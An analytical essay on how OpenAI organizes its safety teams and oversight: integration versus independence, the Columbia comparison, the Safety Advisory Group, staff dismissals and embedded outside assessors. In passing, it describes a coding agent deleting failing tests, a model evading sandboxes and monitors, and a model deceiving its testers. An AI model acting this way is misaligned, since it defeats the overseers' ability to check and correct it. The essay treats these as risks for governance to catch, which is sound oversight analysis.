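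Dividing safety work by stage shares a weakness with dividing it by time horizon, because each model has to pass from one set of protections to another. OpenAI tries to reduce the harm from these handovers by reviewing the alerts from internal use again before it releases a model. Its plan describes protections and not how staff are organized, so the same people could follow a model through all three stages and avoid most of the handovers. But the plan has no stage for a model that nobody has begun to train, so the Superalignment team's work on superintelligence would have had no place in it until it was almost too late to start that work.

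### Close to the work, or independent of it

The best reason to put safety staff inside research is that they can influence a model before its problems become hard to fix. Suppose a researcher is about to reward a coding agent for every test its code passes. A safety specialist on the same project can point out that the agent may learn to delete the tests it fails. If a separate team discovers this two months later, after the training run has ended, it may have to settle for a monitor that catches some of the deletions.

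A separate team's warnings can also be filed without being acted on, according to TNW's account of the case for OpenAI's arrangement. Because the people who write the assessments don't work on the model, even a correct assessment can have no effect on it.

Independence matters most when a safety team has bad news to report. If a safety researcher's manager also wants to release the model soon, the researcher has to make an unwelcome argument to the person who decides on promotions. Even without any threat, the researcher might describe a doubtful result a little too favorably, and the manager might sincerely believe it.

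There is also a case for one group that sees every risk, because dangers in one area can undo the protections in another. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI gives the example of a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for a long time. Such a model might get around the company's sandboxes and monitors, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and limit all the other risks. The biology lead's plan might depend on those monitors, so the cybersecurity lead needs to tell the biology lead if a model might be able to get around them.

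Separate safety teams don't automatically provide that overview. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete in 2025 that details of safety procedures had been "very siloed" and that they could never really tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it.

### Specialists who disagree

Companies had to get very different specialists to cooperate long before AI labs existed. In *Organization and Environment* (1967), Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch of Harvard Business School compared ten companies, of which six made plastics, two made packaged food and two made containers. They used interviews and questionnaires to measure how differently managers in research, sales and production thought and worked, which they called differentiation. For example, researchers tended to look further ahead than production managers, and some departments had many more formal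 rules than others. They also measured how well departments worked together, which they called integration, and compared both measures with each company's recent performance.

The more departments differed, the harder they generally found it to cooperate. But the most successful plastics companies, whose technology was changing quickly, had very different departments that worked together well. They relied on integrators, people or whole departments whose job was to connect the specialists. Good integrators understood how each side thought, and the specialists listened to them because of their knowledge of the subject. Managers in these companies also tended to argue disagreements out instead of smoothing them over. The more successful container company was in a business that changed much less, so its departments were more alike and it could coordinate them through the ordinary chain of command.

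An AI company is much more like a plastics company of the 1960s than a container company, so the study gives some support to both sides of the argument about OpenAI. It suggests that safety staff should keep their own ways of thinking, including their suspicion and longer view, even if they share a boss with the people who train models, and that somebody should work full time on connecting the two groups. Glaese, who led alignment and was already a vice president of research, is a plausible choice for that job.

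Lawrence and Lorsch studied only ten companies, and the successful ones may simply have had more money for coordinators. A larger problem with applying their findings to AI labs is that research, sales and production all benefited when the company sold more plastic, whereas a safety team sometimes has to argue that the company should stop selling for a while. Effective integrators in the study tended to feel responsible for the success of the whole product, which helps when settling a dispute between sales and production but is dangerous when deciding whether to believe an alarming test result.

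### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart as it returned to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing during launch 16 days earlier and damaged its heat protection. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers never obtained them. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report blamed NASA's organization as well as the foam.

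NASA had plenty of safety staff, but the Board found that those who supported the shuttle programme depended on it for most of their funding, which weakened them as independent advisers. The programme was also under pressure to keep to a launch schedule for building the International Space Station. Safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam but were passive, and the worried engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when normally the managers would have had to show that it was safe.

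People usually take this as an argument for separation, but some of the Board's findings support integration. The Board also criticized NASA because its system safety specialists, who study how the parts of a spacecraft can fail together, worked apart from the mainstream engineers and had too little influence on design. NASA's safety staff were also too dependent on the programme to challenge it, so they had the drawbacks of both separation and integration.

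The Board recommended an independent technical authority to set technical requirements and decide on any exceptions. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. Headquarters would also get direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff, with its own resources. NASA would reorganize the office that was supposed to integrate all the parts of the shuttle.

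By that standard, OpenAI's merger is worrying mainly if it gives research leaders control over the safety teams' budget and the final judgment of their work. It would be less worrying if safety staff worked with researchers every day but someone outside research assessed the evidence for a release. The comparison with NASA is limited because NASA flew the same few shuttles for more than 20 years, while OpenAI may have a new model every few weeks. If an independent authority took three months over each decision, OpenAI would either be unable to release anything or, more likely, stop consulting it. But a short deadline also makes it easier to accept a comforting explanation, so OpenAI's faster pace doesn't justify letting the people who face the deadline decide.

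### The Safety Advisory Group

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, has the broadest view of safety at the company. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, it receives one report on what a model can do and, if the model is dangerous enough, another on the planned protections. The second report covers both malicious users and a misaligned model, so separating misuse from misalignment shouldn't hide a problem from the group. It can recommend a release, ask for more tests, or propose safer conditions. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and the group's recommendation.

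The group is much less independent than the authority the Columbia board wanted. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair. They can reject its advice or decide without it. Under the framework, the group can't "filibuster", presumably so that it can't block a launch by failing to reach a conclusion. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which Zico Kolter leads, oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. So OpenAI's strongest independent check is several levels away from the people who run the tests.

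The group's view is also narrower than it sounds, because the framework covers only catastrophic harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025. A flattering chatbot that harmed people one at a time would still fall outside the framework. But the group has since gained other work. It may review decisions at each of the three stages OpenAI described in November 2026, and it settles disagreements about whether to disclose an incident, according to 日本時事新聞.

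A committee like this depends a lot on its members, and the 2025 framework doesn't name them. A spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group and was "functionally heading up all of the governance work". Agarwal left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. OpenAI always meant the chair to rotate, so her departure may not have left a gap in the committee. But in the same month Heidecke's exit became public and OpenAI put the safety teams under Glaese, and new people need time to learn which warnings to take seriously.

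OpenAI has also proposed reviewing the evidence earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would amount to a safety case, the kind of detailed, evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says it's hard to be as rigorous about AI as about aircraft. Still, a reviewer who could question a training run before it continued would have some of the early influence that people want from integration, without reporting to the head of research.

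### Three dismissals

Jasmine Wang, who helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, lost her job in October 2026, along with Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on safety and alignment, and much of their work involved people outside their own teams. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning people can tell what a model is doing from the reasoning it writes down.

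CBS News reported that OpenAI defended the dismissals and alleged a breach of trust. The three responded in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of a leak to The Information about new kinds of models that would be harder to monitor. They say the leak damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such models.

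Korbak says OpenAI was still writing its rules for outside investigators during the investigation, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. When she later opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

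The letter and the company's defence don't show who is right. Any company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, and the three people who lost their jobs have an interest in how others see it. But the dispute exposes a problem with integrating safety teams into the rest of the company. Somebody has to carry information between the researchers, the executives and the outside experts, and that person will handle a lot of secrets under rules that may be unclear. If colleagues conclude that doing this is likely to get them fired, they will share much less, even if the reporting lines stay the same.

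Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organizations. They also asked it not to build models that are harder to monitor, and to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They feared the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop or weaken that promise.

### Assessors inside the company

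OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with four outside organizations. Their staff would work inside OpenAI but have another employer, which in theory combines closeness with independence.

The four organizations have different tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They want to know whether training encourages models to undermine the company's controls, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including problems that the company's own monitors may have missed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how good OpenAI's alignment tests are. Goodfire, an interpretability startup, will study model internals,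 mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

The access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it and the partners are credible. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different commitment, under the White House Accord, and didn't mention Altman's promise. He hopes the programme is a first step towards the original pledge, but suspects it is a retreat.

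Under the terms Transluce has published, its pilot lasts six weeks from early December and covers a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. OpenAI provides the computing power but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff, so Transluce avoids the kind of financial dependence that weakened NASA's safety staff. But OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should make an unreasonable refusal more embarrassing.

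Goodfire's independence looks weaker. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. It could still be useful, because OpenAI's researchers may act sooner on findings from a helpful contractor than on findings from a critic. But a company that needs someone to report uncomfortable findings to the public should probably ask one of the other three.

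The assessors also can't publish everything they learn. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, though Apollo says the company can't ask them to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These rules protect real secrets, but they may also make an employee's warning hard to publish when the company has most reason to dispute it.

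The most important restriction may be that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was one of these. If Transluce's staff discovered in December that a similar model was deceiving its testers, they couldn't disclose this in their public report. They could take the finding to OpenAI's executives or directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted report. Altman left that committee in 2024, so at least some of the people who read the report won't be responsible for the next launch.
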